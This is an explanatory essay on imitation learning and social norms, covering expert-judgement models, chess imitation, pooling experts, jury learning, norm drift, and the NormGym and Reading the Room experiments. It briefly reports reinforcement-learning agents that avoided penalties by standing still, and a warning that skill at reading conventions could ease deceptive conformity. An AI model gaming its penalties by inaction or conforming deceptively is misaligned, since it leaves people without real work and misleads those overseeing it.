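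The models beat the judges every time, but random weights did about as well as the judges' own, and equal weights did better in every row. So most of the gain came from applying reasonable weights consistently, and the experts' particular weights added little. Dawes thinks people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. He describes a study in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated each case's overall severity. The ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a statistical model based on the features the same doctors had coded did predict survival.

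Dawes knew of one published case in which people outperformed models of their own judgement. Bank loan officers predicted bankruptcies slightly better than models of them did (74 per cent correct against 72). When a reanalysis rescaled some skewed financial ratios, most of the officers did worse than their models.

These findings apply where someone can eventually measure the outcome and where each recorded feature always counts in the same direction, regardless of the other features. The features in the park example may not meet the second condition. A motor is a reason to keep a quad bike out, but it hardly counts against a wheelchair, so no single weight for motors would suit both.

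### Chess models that outperform their players

A policy trained to imitate many people can follow their majority view, but only if it chooses the most likely action instead of sampling. Suppose one warden is always right about bicycles and right half the time about vans, and another is always right about vans and right half the time about bicycles. If requests are split evenly between bicycles and vans, each warden is right 75 per cent of the time. A clone trained on both wardens' decisions gives the right answer a probability of 0.75 on every request. It is also right 75 per cent of the time if it samples from those probabilities, but it is right every time if it always gives the most likely answer.

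Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove general versions of both results in *Transcendence*. When each case is equally likely to go to any of the experts, a model that perfectly copies the mixture gets the experts' average score, so it cannot beat the best of them. To do that, it must favour the more likely answers, which engineers control with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model draws from the probabilities it has learned, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely answer.

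The researchers tested this with chess games from Lichess. They trained one network only on games between players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300 and a third on players up to 1500. The networks learned to continue the written record of a game, without seeing a board or being told the players' ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two networks reached a rating of around 1500, well above anyone they had learned from. At a temperature of 1 they did not exceed their sources. (The ratings come from 300 games per network against Stockfish, so they only estimate how the networks would do against people.)

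Much of the gain came from a minority of positions. For the weakest network, choosing the most likely move raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This pattern is consistent with the vote mainly removing blunders, which differ from player to player.

The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than they did. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these players' choices were too similar, and they did find less variety in the moves of stronger groups. But they could measure variety only in positions that had come up more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middle game. The explanation fits the earlier finding that networks trained on a single rating band outplay the players they copy only in the weaker bands.

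The method therefore works only if people make different mistakes, the best action is also the most common one, and the policy picks that action. It also requires agreement about what counts as best. Zhang and colleagues add that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a copy can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

### When the likeliest answer takes sides

Suppose the park has confirmed that the 60/40 split comes from a dispute among its wardens. Some put access first and always allow the scooters, while others put quiet first and always refuse them. A model trained to copy the wardens still has to give the next rider an answer.

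If the copy always gives the most likely answer, it allows every scooter, even though 40 per cent of these requests were previously refused to preserve quiet. It would do the same if the split were 51 to 49 or 99 to 1, so its answer does not reflect the size of the minority or the quality of the minority's reasons.

If the copy draws its answers at random in the same proportions as the wardens, it allows 60 per cent of requests and refuses the rest. But two riders with identical requests now get different answers 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Riders' answers also used to depend on chance, because they varied with who was on duty, but each warden could defend her answer by a standard she applied to everyone, while only a random number explains the program's answer.

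Neither method involves weighing access against quiet. Someone who weighed them might allow scooters on weekday mornings and refuse them on Sundays, for reasons that both camps could examine. No warden in the file has given that answer, so a faithful copy of the wardens would not give it either.

### What a good prediction of the average shows

Language models can predict average opinion well. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus, made by combining 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 settings. In the United States, 555 people had each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked language models to estimate the average rating for every scenario.

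OpenAI's GPT-4.5, since retired, differed from the average rating by a mean of 0.68 points, less than any of the 555 people did. Three other models from 2025 came closer to the average than at least 98 per cent of the people. When the models' estimates were rounded to whole numbers, as the people's ratings were, the four models still came closer than between 96 and 99.6 per cent of the people.

However, the people gave their own ratings, while the models estimated the average rating. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are reporting what they think the shared norm is. This is plausible for shouting in church, but less so where people hold different standards. Suppose half of the raters give riding a scooter on the lake path a 2 and half give it an 8. A model that estimates 5 has an error of 0 and every person has an error of 3, although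 nobody thinks that 5 is right. Even a person who knew exactly how opinion was divided would have a larger error than the model if she rated the scooter by her own standard.

The average would also be 5 if everyone had answered 5. A model can therefore predict averages perfectly without identifying which norms people dispute, and the study did not have the models predict how widely the ratings would vary. It shows that text contains enough information to estimate average American opinion on everyday conduct, but not that the models can respond appropriately when few people hold the average view.

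The models also shared some of their mistakes. People gave reading in church an average rating of about 6.4, presumably because they thought of hymn books and scripture, while GPT-4.5 gave it 2.7 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 about 2.4. All four models rated mumbling at the cinema too low, though it may be the most polite way to speak there. When one model rated a behaviour too high or too low, the others tended to err in the same direction, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.60. Taking a vote among several language models would therefore remove less error than the calculation for independent judges suggests.

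### Pooling experts with different aims

A compromise between two good policies can be worse than either. Suppose the lake path has a gate at each end. A warden who wants quiet keeps both gates closed to scooters, and one who wants access keeps both open. A copy trained on equal numbers of their decisions opens each gate half the time, independently of the other. Riders get through a quarter of the time, when both gates are open, and the path is quiet a quarter of the time, when both are closed. In the remaining half, only one gate is open, so riders come in at one end, find the other closed and ride back. Tossing a single coin to choose one warden's policy for both gates would give access half the time and quiet the other half.

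Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, prove that pooling data from experts who disagree can produce a poor copy, even with unlimited data. They assume that no expert's policy can be improved on one aim without making it worse on another. In the case they construct, another policy beats the pooled copy on every aim by at least a third of the highest possible score.

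Training a separate copy of each expert avoids this failure, but it wastes data, since experts with different aims still agree about many situations. Both wardens would admit an ambulance. The researchers' method pools only the decisions on which they agree:

1. Keep a separate record for each expert.
2. Find every situation in which two experts acted differently.
3. Put all the decisions about other situations into a common pool.
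4. Train one copy of each expert on her own record plus the pool.

For single decisions, each worth at most one point on any aim, the bound on a copy's average inefficiency is

C · A / (e · N) + D / (e · n)

where A is the number of kinds of situation on which all the experts agree, D is the number on which they do not, N is the total number of recorded decisions and n is the number made by the expert in question. C is 1 if all the experts meet the same mix of situations, and it can rise to N/n if the others never meet some of hers.

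Suppose ten wardens have each decided 1,000 requests, drawn from 1,000 possible kinds, and they agree about 950 of the kinds. If they all see the same mix of requests, pooling their records gives a bound of 0.05, compared with 0.37 when each copy learns from one warden's record alone. But if a warden handles requests that no colleague sees, C can reach 10, and her bound goes back up to 0.37. Pooling helps when experts agree on most things and meet similar cases. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues show that, apart from constant factors, no other method of copying each expert from recordings can do better in every case.

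The same pattern appeared in three small simulated tasks, each with two experts who pursued opposite aims. The fully pooled copy never became efficient, however much data it had. The separate copies became efficient slowly, and the selectively pooled copies needed fewer examples.

The method is less well suited to a real park office. Its basic form assumes that each expert always does the same thing in the same situation, so a single slip would look like a dispute. It also treats a situation as undisputed if only one expert has met it. It produces a separate program for each of the ten wardens, so the office still has to decide which one to use for the scooter request.

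### Predicting each person separately

Jury learning lets someone specify which people's predicted opinions will count. Gordon and colleagues developed it for moderating online comments, using 107,620 comments, each rated by five people for toxicity from 0 to 4. When the researchers reduced the ratings to "toxic" or "not toxic", the raters disagreed with each other 35.9 per cent of the time.

An ordinary classifier learns one answer per comment. Some newer ones predict how raters will split, for example that 40 per cent will call a comment toxic. Gordon and colleagues argue that a moderator also needs to know who disagrees and why. Their model therefore predicts how each of the thousands of raters would score a new comment, based on its text, the rater's recorded characteristics and the rater's past scores.

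The moderator then chooses the makeup of a 12-person jury, such as six women and six men. The program draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted scores within each and reports the median of those averages. It can also find the smallest change to the jury's makeup that would reverse the verdict. Suppose the predicted score for a comment is 0.6 among men and 1.6 among women, and any average above 1 counts as toxic. A jury of four women and eight men would average 0.93 and leave the comment up, but replacing one man with a woman would raise the average to 1.02, and the comment would be removed.

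The new model's predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier. A version given only the groups each rater belonged to was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning about individuals. The ordinary classifier was also much less accurate for some groups than others, with an average error of 0.83 for Asian raters and 1.12 for Black raters. The new model reduced these to 0.62 and 0.65.

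To see whether the choice of jury matters in practice, the researchers asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to design one, and analysed 16 of the designs. Non-white people held 2.9 times as large a share of the seats as they had among the original raters. These juries changed the verdict on 14 per cent of comments. (The form listed the groups side by side, which may have encouraged moderators to spread the seats around.)

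These predicted jurors only vote, whereas real jurors hear each other's arguments, sometimes change their minds, and can reach a compromise that none of them had in mind at the start. The final verdict is still an average, so it can override a minority on the jury as an ordinary classifier does, but the moderator can see which jurors disagree with the verdict and by how much.

### Who decides whose standard counts

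All these methods leave open whose standard the program should follow. Gordon and colleagues argue that this is a normative decision, which the people who build a classifier have to make explicitly. The decision is also political, because it determines which members of a community must live by rules they reject. More data and a lower loss will make a program better at following the chosen standard, but they cannot show that the standard is right.

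Following the majority may not be a fair default, because the majority in a training file is whoever supplied most of the answers. In the toxicity data, 74 per cent of the people who rated the average comment were white. In the park, a warden who works three days a week will outvote a colleague who works two. Nobody elected either majority, and systems of government that rely on majorities usually protect minorities in some way, such as through a second chamber.

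Choosing the jury explicitly can go wrong too, because a moderator who wants a comment to stay up could keep adjusting the jury until it agrees. A tool that finds the smallest change needed to reverse the verdict would make this easy. Someone therefore has to decide who may choose the jury, preferably before anyone knows the verdict.

Analysis can narrow such a choice, as in a dispute over police ammunition in Denver. Dawes recounts that in 1974 the police wanted to replace their standard bullets with hollow-point ones, and civil liberties groups objected. Both sides argued about particular bullets. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve. The policymakers gave three criteria: stopping an attacker from firing back, avoiding serious injury and not endangering bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on all three.

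The policymakers could not agree on how much each criterion should count, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights. This weighting led to a bullet that stopped attackers better than the standard one and was less likely to injure or to endanger bystanders. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

According to Dawes, all but eight of the bullets were worse than some alternative at either stopping an attacker or avoiding harm, and no better at the other. The experts could rule those out without taking sides. To choose among the remaining eight, someone had to decide how much an officer's safety should count against a bystander's. Equal weights were one answer, and they carried authority in Denver because the council adopted the result.

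## When norms change or must be learned on the spot

Wardens who agree with each other today may all decide differently next year. A model trained on their old decisions will then be out of date, even if it was accurate when the office installed it.

### What a change does to a frozen copy

Suppose a copy gives the wrong answer to 5 per cent of requests under the current standard. The council then adopts a new standard that reverses the right answer for 12 per cent of requests, and nobody retrains the copy. On those requests, its former right answers are now wrong and its former mistakes are now right. If x per cent of all requests are both former mistakes and reversed, the new error rate, in per cent, is

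5 + 12 − 2x

Since x can range from 0 to 5, the new error rate is between 7 and 17 per cent. If the old mistakes were spread evenly over all requests, x would be 0.6 and the new error rate 15.8 per cent. A perfect copy of the old standard would now be wrong on 12 per cent of requests.

Testing the copy on old files will show an error rate of 5 per cent however much the standard has changed, because the files contain the old answers. To detect the change, the wardens would have to decide some requests again under the new standard. A hundred would be enough, since the copy would get 16 of them wrong, give or take 4, instead of 5.

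Correcting the copy takes more data than that. In the earlier example, the file held 900 scooter refusals from before the change and 100 permissions from after it, all undated. If the office adds new decisions without removing old ones, it needs another 800 permissions before the copy is as likely to allow a scooter as to refuse it. At 100 scooter requests a month, that takes eight months.

The office could instead discard all decisions made before the change, but that would leave little to train on. With 1,000 decisions, Foster and colleagues' bound on the copy's shortfall is 0.14, slightly worse than the 12 per cent error of a perfect copy of the old standard. The bound covers the worst case, so a real copy would probably need fewer decisions to do as well. A better plan is to treat the wardens before and after the change as two experts and pool only the decisions on which they agree, as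 Sheebaelhamd and colleagues do for experts with different aims. The office would still need new decisions to find out where the two differ.

Language models have the same problem on a larger scale, because all the text they learn to imitate was written before a cut-off date. Wynn, Satija and colleagues argue in *Reading the Room* (2026) that stored knowledge cannot keep up with norms, the standards a community enforces by disapproval, exclusion or punishment. Norms differ between groups, are often unwritten, and can emerge or shift within a single series of meetings. A system that joins a new group would therefore have to work out the group's norms on the spot, from what people do and how they react.

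### Fifty arbitrary norms in a simulated café

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can learn norms on the spot. A newcomer enters a small grid world, laid out as a café, with five to nine other agents. It has to reach a seat or the counter and then leave. The community has one hidden norm. An agent that breaks the norm can still complete its move, but a red cross appears on the agent for one step.

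The researchers made the norms arbitrary, so that a model could not simply recall them from its training text. There are 50, in four families:

- Access norms limit where agents may go, for example by forbidding the left door.
- Procedure norms limit how or when they move, for example only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination norms set the shape of the queue, for example a zigzag.
- Allocation norms share out doors, seats or space, for example by giving each shirt colour its own exit.

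The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm, and after each one it can revise a written statement of what it thinks the norm is. At least one of the other agents does not know the norm, so the newcomer can observe violations. It then keeps its final statement and plays new episodes, some in the café and some in another setting, such as a bank or a library. Li and colleagues designed these episodes so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. An episode counts as a success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without violating the norm.

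| Newcomer | Success in the café | Success in a new setting | Goals reached in the café |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Best of four smaller models | 3.3% | 4.0% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100.0% |

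The three large models could usually find their way to the seat and the door. GPT-5.6 Sol could also follow a norm once told what it was, so most of its failures came from failing to work out the norm. Of the top two models, Opus 5 did better in café episodes with queueing norms, succeeding in 67 per cent against 21 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-5.6 Sol did better on allocation, with 48 per cent against 30 per cent.

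The human figure shows that people could solve the tasks, which is what Li and colleagues wanted to confirm, but it does not show that an average person would beat Opus 5. Fifty people tried two norms each from a set of 25, so about four people tried each norm, and the table gives only the best result for each norm. If every person had a 40 per cent chance of succeeding, at least one of four would succeed 87 per cent of the time.

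The problem was also hard for networks that had a score to learn from. The researchers trained small networks from scratch by reinforcement learning, for a million steps on each norm, with 10 points for each goal and a penalty of 20 for each violation. The better design succeeded in 12.7 per cent of café episodes. Many of these networks seem to have learned to avoid penalties by standing still. They waited on about 55 per cent of steps, and in about a fifth of episodes they waited the whole time.

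### What the models learned from

A newcomer to the café can learn from its own violations, other agents' violations, and moves that nobody punishes. The models' statements of the norm improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after unpunished moves. Most of the improvement came in the first 50 steps. After that, the models kept breaking norms but got little better at stating them.

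In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded at step 40 that agents must not move within six squares of a member of another group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves and none was punished. Punishment in this world is certain and immediate, so the first unpunished move was enough to refute the belief. The model kept the belief until step 96, when it was punished for a move of its own.

Forgetting does not fully explain this, because even though the model's memory covered only the last ten steps, at that rate it would have held about 30 of the counterexamples at any time. The form of the evidence may explain more. The prompt described the newcomer's own punishments in words, while other agents' punishments appeared as a mark in the picture. Most human participants said they relied on watching others, or about equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

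Learning mainly from one's own mistakes is acceptable in a simulated café, but it would be hard to defend a program in the park office that had to refuse a wheelchair before it learned to admit them, especially if it had already seen the wardens admit 173.

The models also inferred too many rules. Opus 5 often finished with four or more, and 43 per cent of all the rules it stated were spurious, meaning that the norm neither contained nor implied them. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the rules. In a separate check, people agreed with about 70 per cent of its judgements about the models' beliefs. For one queueing norm, Opus 5 described the queue correctly but added a required exit route and several areas to avoid. Extra rules like these do not necessarily cause violations, so the success rate may not reflect them.

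Li and colleagues then tried to teach the missing skill to a small model with 4 billion parameters, training it on 33 of the norms and testing it on the other 17. In one version of the training, which was close to imitation learning, the model first copied successful episodes by other language models and was then rewarded for choosing what a planner with access to the norm would choose. On single situations under unfamiliar norms, it chose correctly 56 per cent of the time, up from 26 per cent. Over whole episodes, where one violation means failure, its success rate rose only from 0 to 2 per cent.

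Combining this with practice at judging whether other agents' moves broke the norm gave the best result, a success rate of 13.7 per cent (seven of 51 episodes). Even this model hardly changed its beliefs after watching others. The experiment used a small model and a short training run, so it provides little evidence about how the same training would affect a large model.

### Copying habits that nobody enforces

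In the café, copying the others is a fairly safe way to avoid punishment. It is less satisfactory when the others also have personal habits. *Reading the Room* tests whether a newcomer can tell norms from personal habits.

Three language models debate difficult multiple-choice questions. Two of them, both copies of GPT-5 nano, know a hidden norm about how to write. The third is a newcomer, the small model Gemma 3 4B, which answers more questions correctly when it can read the others' reasoning. The other two share their reasoning only if the newcomer's last message followed the norm. Otherwise they reply "No response." and give no explanation. The newcomer mostly watches at first and takes part more often as the 50 questions go on.

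The 48 norms include using a star symbol, writing exactly three paragraphs, opening with the invented word "gramblix" and replacing every "and" with "drendal". A newcomer with nothing but a memory of the last ten debates mostly failed to follow them, even when the researchers used a version of Claude Sonnet. They therefore added a second model that edits each message before the newcomer sends it, and tried four designs:

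- Direct editing makes the message consistent with the other agents' past messages. The instructions do not mention norms at all.
- Infer and edit first writes down what the norm seems to be, then applies it.
- The contrastive design compares the established members' messages with newcomer messages that they refused to answer.
- The theory-of-mind design estimates what each of the other agents believes the norm to be.

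Direct editing, which is plain imitation, worked best, following the norm 61 per cent of the time on average. Writing the rule down first helped only if the editing model was strong, with rates of 63 per cent for Gemma 4 31B, 12 per cent for GPT-5 nano and 6 per cent for Qwen3 8B. These rates depend on both working out the norm and applying it, since a model may correctly infer that the word "true" must appear exactly twice and still miscount. On average, models followed norms that required an exact count only 17 per cent of the time.

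Wynn and colleagues then gave the established members habits that nobody enforced. In one debate the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but the members also used a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" out of habit. The theory-of-mind editor concluded that every response must contain all four. In another debate the norm was to include the star, but the contrastive editor named only "velmish", which was one of the habits.

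Over-imitation means copying habits that no norm requires along with the behaviour that a norm does require. Editors that followed the norm better also over-imitated more. The designs that took refusals into account still over-imitated, though somewhat less.

A newcomer could in principle separate norm from habit. If one member uses a star and the other doesn't, but they still answer each other, the star is not required. The newcomer could also leave the star out once and see whether anyone replies. The car that brakes when its dashboard light is on needs the same remedy.

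Over-imitation can also be sensible. If the newcomer loses 0.01 points for including a star and 1 point for a refusal, it should include the star whenever the chance that the norm requires it is above 1 per cent. Children also copy pointless actions, apparently because they take them for norms, but in experiments that Wynn and colleagues cite, they copied fewer when copying had a downside.

The researchers therefore made copying harder by limiting the newcomer to 200 words, telling both it and its editor about the limit, and giving the other members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet or setting out at least twelve numbered steps. Accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply for nearly every design, and by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, the strongest editor. A selective learner would have dropped the long-winded habits and still followed the norm.

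Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying indiscriminately and ran out of room. This is the most likely explanation, since the designs that had over-imitated the most also saw their scores fall the most. But they infer the copying from the falling scores, and a sonnet at the top of every message might also have lowered scores by making a small symbol harder to spot.

### Two tests of distraction compared

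Li and colleagues ran a similar test and got a more encouraging result. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody punished. The model still succeeded in every episode for six of the eight norms. Its results got worse on the other two, both of which put a door off limits. In one of these, it inferred rules about queueing and right of way from the other agents' pauses and missed the rule about the door.

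One difference is that GPT-5.6 Sol is much stronger than the 4-billion-parameter newcomer in the debates, and probably stronger than any of the models that edited its messages. However, scale alone may not prevent over-imitation, since Opus 5, the most successful model in the café, stated many spurious rules.

The choice of norms also favours GPT-5.6 Sol, because Li and colleagues tested it only on norms it had already mastered. *Reading the Room* covers norms its models had learned badly or not at all. Copying everything makes more sense for a learner that is unsure of the real norm.

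Another difference is that Wynn and colleagues counted every copied habit, while Li and colleagues mainly counted whether the newcomer still reached its goals without a violation. For the access and allocation norms, the extra habit was to pause after every move, so a newcomer that copied it would take longer but could still count as fully successful. For the procedure norms, the others all left by the same door, but the newcomer had instructions to use a particular door, so it had a clear reason not to follow them.

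GPT-5.6 Sol's result therefore shows that a strong model can usually retain a norm it is able to learn when irrelevant habits surround it, but not that the model would avoid picking up those habits too. This matters for a program in the park office, which should learn the wardens' standards but not, say, one warden's dislike of tandems.

### Completing patterns or detecting enforcement

Joel Leibo and colleagues, in *A theory of appropriateness that accounts for norms of rationality* (2026), argue that people themselves act appropriately by completing learned patterns, which challenges the natural reading of these results as a failure of mere copying. If they are right, a visitor may lower her voice in a cathedral because she recognises the kind of place it is and does what people do there, without having inferred a rule from anyone's punishment. A program that completes the same patterns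 would then be doing what people do, and its inability to state the rule would not count against it.

Imitation can also work when norms change. Suppose a program learns from several hundred park offices' decisions on scooter requests, and each request is recorded with the office's last twenty decisions. Some offices changed their standards, so their files show a long run of refusals followed by three permissions. For the next request, a policy that ignores the recent decisions might give "allow" a probability of 0.1, while a policy that has learned that such reversals usually last might give it 0.95. If the office allows the request, the first policy's loss is 2.30 and the second's is 0.05. The ordinary cloning loss is therefore lower for a policy that keeps up with change, provided that the recorded situation includes people's recent behaviour.

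However, someone else has to grant the first three permissions. Once the program handles every request, the last twenty decisions are its own, so it will continue its own pattern. To detect a change in the town's views, it would need other evidence, such as appeals, complaints or a memo from the council.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who worked on both *NormGym* and *Reading the Room*, centres her account on such reactions. She argues that AI systems need normative competence, the ability to notice when a community sanctions someone, work out which behaviour caused it, and adjust. Wynn and colleagues argue that norms exist because members of a group enforce them, and that almost any arbitrary rule can last if enough people enforce it. What everyone does is therefore a poor guide to what the group requires, since all the wardens may sign in blue ink without anybody caring about the colour.

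The second step, working out the cause, is difficult because people seldom explain their sanctions. They go quiet, avoid the offender or stop cooperating. Wynn and colleagues add that the usual ways of aligning a model with people's preferences cannot follow norms as they shift, because they fix a target in advance even when they allow for disagreement between people.

The two positions are closer than they look, because a pattern can include sanctions. A program that completes patterns could in principle learn that silence follows a missing lightning bolt but not a missing star. The dispute is over whether training on behaviour will actually teach that distinction. The spurious rules and copied habits suggest that it has not done so reliably yet. However, direct editing followed norms better than the designs built around refusals did. None of the models tested had learned by imitation alone,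 so their failures cannot be attributed entirely to copying.

Normative competence would also leave part of the problem of judgement unsolved, because a system can detect what a community enforces without being able to tell whether the community should enforce it. If the staff at St George's had frowned on any colleague who marked foreign applicants fairly, a newcomer with perfect normative competence would have learned to mark those applicants down. Wynn and colleagues warn that skill at picking up unstated conventions could make deceptive conformity easier.

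### Can a program copy the way people learn?

People keep learning after their first weeks in a job. A warden who starts out unsure about scooters may have a settled and defensible view a year later, after watching the lake path and arguing with her colleagues. A program that imitates her well enough might learn as she does, but *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that imitation can copy what someone has learned but not the process by which they keep learning.

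The sceptics' main example is AlphaZero. It is easy to train a network to copy its moves at one moment, but the sceptics doubt that a general-purpose network could absorb the whole process of search and self-play by which it improves. One of them proposed a test:

1. Train AlphaZero at chess until it reaches an Elo rating of 2500, then stop.
2. Train an ordinary network on a full record of how AlphaZero developed from 0 to 2500, including as many of its intermediate versions as the experimenter likes.
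3. Let the network carry the improvement forward by prediction alone, without playing itself and without any further change to its weights.

The question is whether the result could play at 3500. A player at that level would be expected to score about 99.7 per cent of the points against the last version in the record.

A first reply is that a language model can carry out a search by writing out its steps as text, as it can for any algorithm. It could write down a Go position with an estimate of its value, do the same for likely continuations, and use their estimates to correct the first. A model that can read 200,000 tokens (fragments of words) at a time has room for about 200 positions, an eighth of the 1,600 simulations that AlphaGo Zero ran for each move of self-play, so the method would be slow, though it might work in principle. But this proposal also trains the network on the corrected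 estimates, which the third step of the test rules out.

Another defender of imitation agreed that present methods would fail the test but expected future ones to pass, if the imitator could use the same simulator and play about as many games. The two sides disagree partly about what counts as imitation. For the defender, a system whose only aim is to predict a person faithfully over months is still an imitator, even if it has to learn new things to keep its predictions accurate. The sceptics reply that if a programmer has built in a loop that gathers new data and retrains the network, the learning comes from that loop. They accept that imitation could in principle identify which of a known family of learning methods a person uses, but somebody would first have to write down a family that contains the right one.

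Defenders of imitation learning reasonably argue that unfamiliar situations are also a challenge for programs trained on rewards. Such a program has to work out what would earn a reward, while an imitator has to work out what the expert would do. It isn't obvious that the imitator's task is harder, and both programs could use planning or calculation.

The sceptics accept that language models learn within a conversation, but think this captures only what a person works out in seconds, not what she comes to understand over weeks or months. The experiments with hidden norms are near the short end of that range, with 200 steps in the café and 50 questions in the debates. The models struggled in these experiments because they ignored or misread evidence, so a longer memory alone would probably not have helped much.

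Training a copied policy further by another method can make it lose the behaviour it copied. If a program learns Pac-Man from people who were all kind to the ghosts, and then trains to raise its score, it will soon stop being kind to them. In Diplomacy, a program that started from human games likewise moved away from human play during ordinary self-play.

The park office can avoid this by retraining only on new decisions by its wardens. The wardens then learn the new norms, and the program copies them after a delay. Some requests must therefore still go to wardens, and the office should choose these at random, because a file of only hard cases would not show how decisions on ordinary ones had changed. If the office receives 10,000 requests a year and sends a random 1% to wardens, it will have about 100 new decisions by the end of the year. That is enough to notice a change, but far too few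 to retrain the program.

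## Applying a rule whose wording does not settle the case

Even a program that has kept up with every change in the wardens' standards will meet requests that the rule's wording does not settle, like Hart's roller skates. A warden then usually considers the rule's purpose as well as what its words cover. Researchers have measured how people combine the two and tested whether language models do so in the same way.

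### Clean shoes and dirty feet

Suppose an apartment owner bans shoes indoors to keep the floor clean. A visitor can violate the rule's wording, its purpose, both or neither.

| Visitor | Breaks the wording | Defeats the purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dirty boots | Yes | Yes |
| Brand new shoes | Yes | No |
| Bare feet, very dirty | No | Yes |
| Bare feet, clean | No | No |

The boots and the clean feet are easy cases. Someone who considers only the wording will say the new shoes break the rule and the dirty feet do not, while someone who considers only the purpose will say the opposite.

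Most people give some weight to both. As a rough model, suppose a person rates her agreement that the visitor broke the rule, from 1 to 7, as

rating = a + t · T + p · P

where T is 1 if the visitor broke the wording and 0 otherwise, P is 1 if the visitor defeated the purpose and 0 otherwise, t and p are the weights she gives to text and purpose, and a is her rating when neither applies. If a is 1.5, t is 3 and p is 2, she gives the clean feet 1.5, the dirty feet 3.5, the new shoes 4.5 and the boots 6.5. Someone with the two weights the other way round would swap the ratings of the dirty feet and the new shoes, but would agree with her about the boots and the clean feet.

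A program can therefore learn only the sum of the two weights from easy cases. If the park office's file contained only cases about lorries and pedestrians, the program could learn it perfectly without learning how much weight the wardens give the wording.

### Comparing models with people

In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) tested whether language models apply such rules as people do or only repeat answers from their training data. The usual vignettes were already online, so they wrote matching new ones. In one old vignette, a restaurant bans dogs so that pets won't disturb customers. A blind man brings a well-trained guide dog, and another customer brings a naughty pet monkey. The new version has a service dog and a squawking parrot.

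The first experiment covered four rules, about dogs in a restaurant, vehicles in a park, shoes indoors and shooting wild animals. Each of 115 people rated 16 cases, either all old or all new. The researchers also ran GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2 90B 240 times each. The new cases were written after the training data of all four models ended.

The rule's wording and its purpose both affected the ratings given by human participants and by every model. Among the participants, breaking the wording raised the rating by about 3.1 points in the old vignettes and 2.8 in the new ones. Nunes and colleagues had predicted no difference between the two sets, and they have not identified its cause. All four models also gave the wording less weight in the new vignettes, which suggests that they responded to something real in the cases. However, their shift was larger than the participants',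 and familiarity with the old vignettes could explain the excess.

In a second experiment, the researchers changed the instructions, reversed the numbering of the scale and used four newer, cheaper models. They averaged the ratings for each case and compared the models' averages with people's. The median correlation was 0.91, and the lowest was 0.775, for GPT-5 Mini.

A correlation this high means that a model ranks the cases much as people do, but it may still disagree with them about which cases are violations. If people rate four cases 1, 3, 5 and 7 and a model rates them 4, 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is perfect. But if any rating above 4 counts as a violation, people find two violations and the model finds three.

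The models' answers also varied less than people's. In the first experiment, the standard deviation of the ratings for a single case averaged 1.16 among people and between 0.57 and 0.70 for the models, although the difference from people was not statistically significant for Gemini and Llama. The models' answers varied less even though the researchers had set each model's temperature to match the spread of human answers as closely as possible. A model can therefore reproduce the average verdict on the new shoes while giving far fewer dissenting verdicts than a group of people would.

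### Four seconds or fifteen

People give more weight to a rule's text and less to its purpose when they have longer to answer. Nunes and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which some people had to answer within 4 seconds and others had to wait 15 seconds first. When people answered quickly, breaking the rule's wording raised the share who saw a violation by 48 percentage points, and defeating its purpose raised it by 39. After the wait, the increases were 66 and 24 points. One explanation is that the purpose drives an immediate moral reaction, which people can suppress given time to think.

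A warden may give more weight to a rule's purpose when she answers requests at a busy counter than when she answers letters, without having changed her mind about the rule. A program trained on her counter decisions would then differ from one trained on her letters, and no one could tell from the cloning loss which program was closer to her considered view.

Nunes and colleagues gave language models the same vignettes with a reminder either that they had only 4 seconds to answer or that they must reflect for 15. The reminder could not change how long a model actually had, because nearly every answer was a single number. It did not affect the answers of GPT-4o or Llama. When someone had broken only the wording of a rule, Gemini counted this as breaking the rule 54 per cent of the time with the 4-second reminder and 70 per cent with the 15-second one. For Claude 3 Opus, the figures were 89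 and 98 per cent.

Of the four newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash shifted in the same way as people. Qwen 3 and GPT-5 Mini gave the purpose more weight after the supposed delay, the opposite of what people did. These effects depended much more on the exact instructions than the basic effects of text and purpose did.

Nunes and colleagues argue that a model with a firm grasp of rules should ignore the reminder, because it isn't short of time. They accept that such a model will resemble people less. A program should take a warden's hurry into account if it is meant to predict her decisions, but it has no reason to imitate that hurry if it makes the decisions itself.

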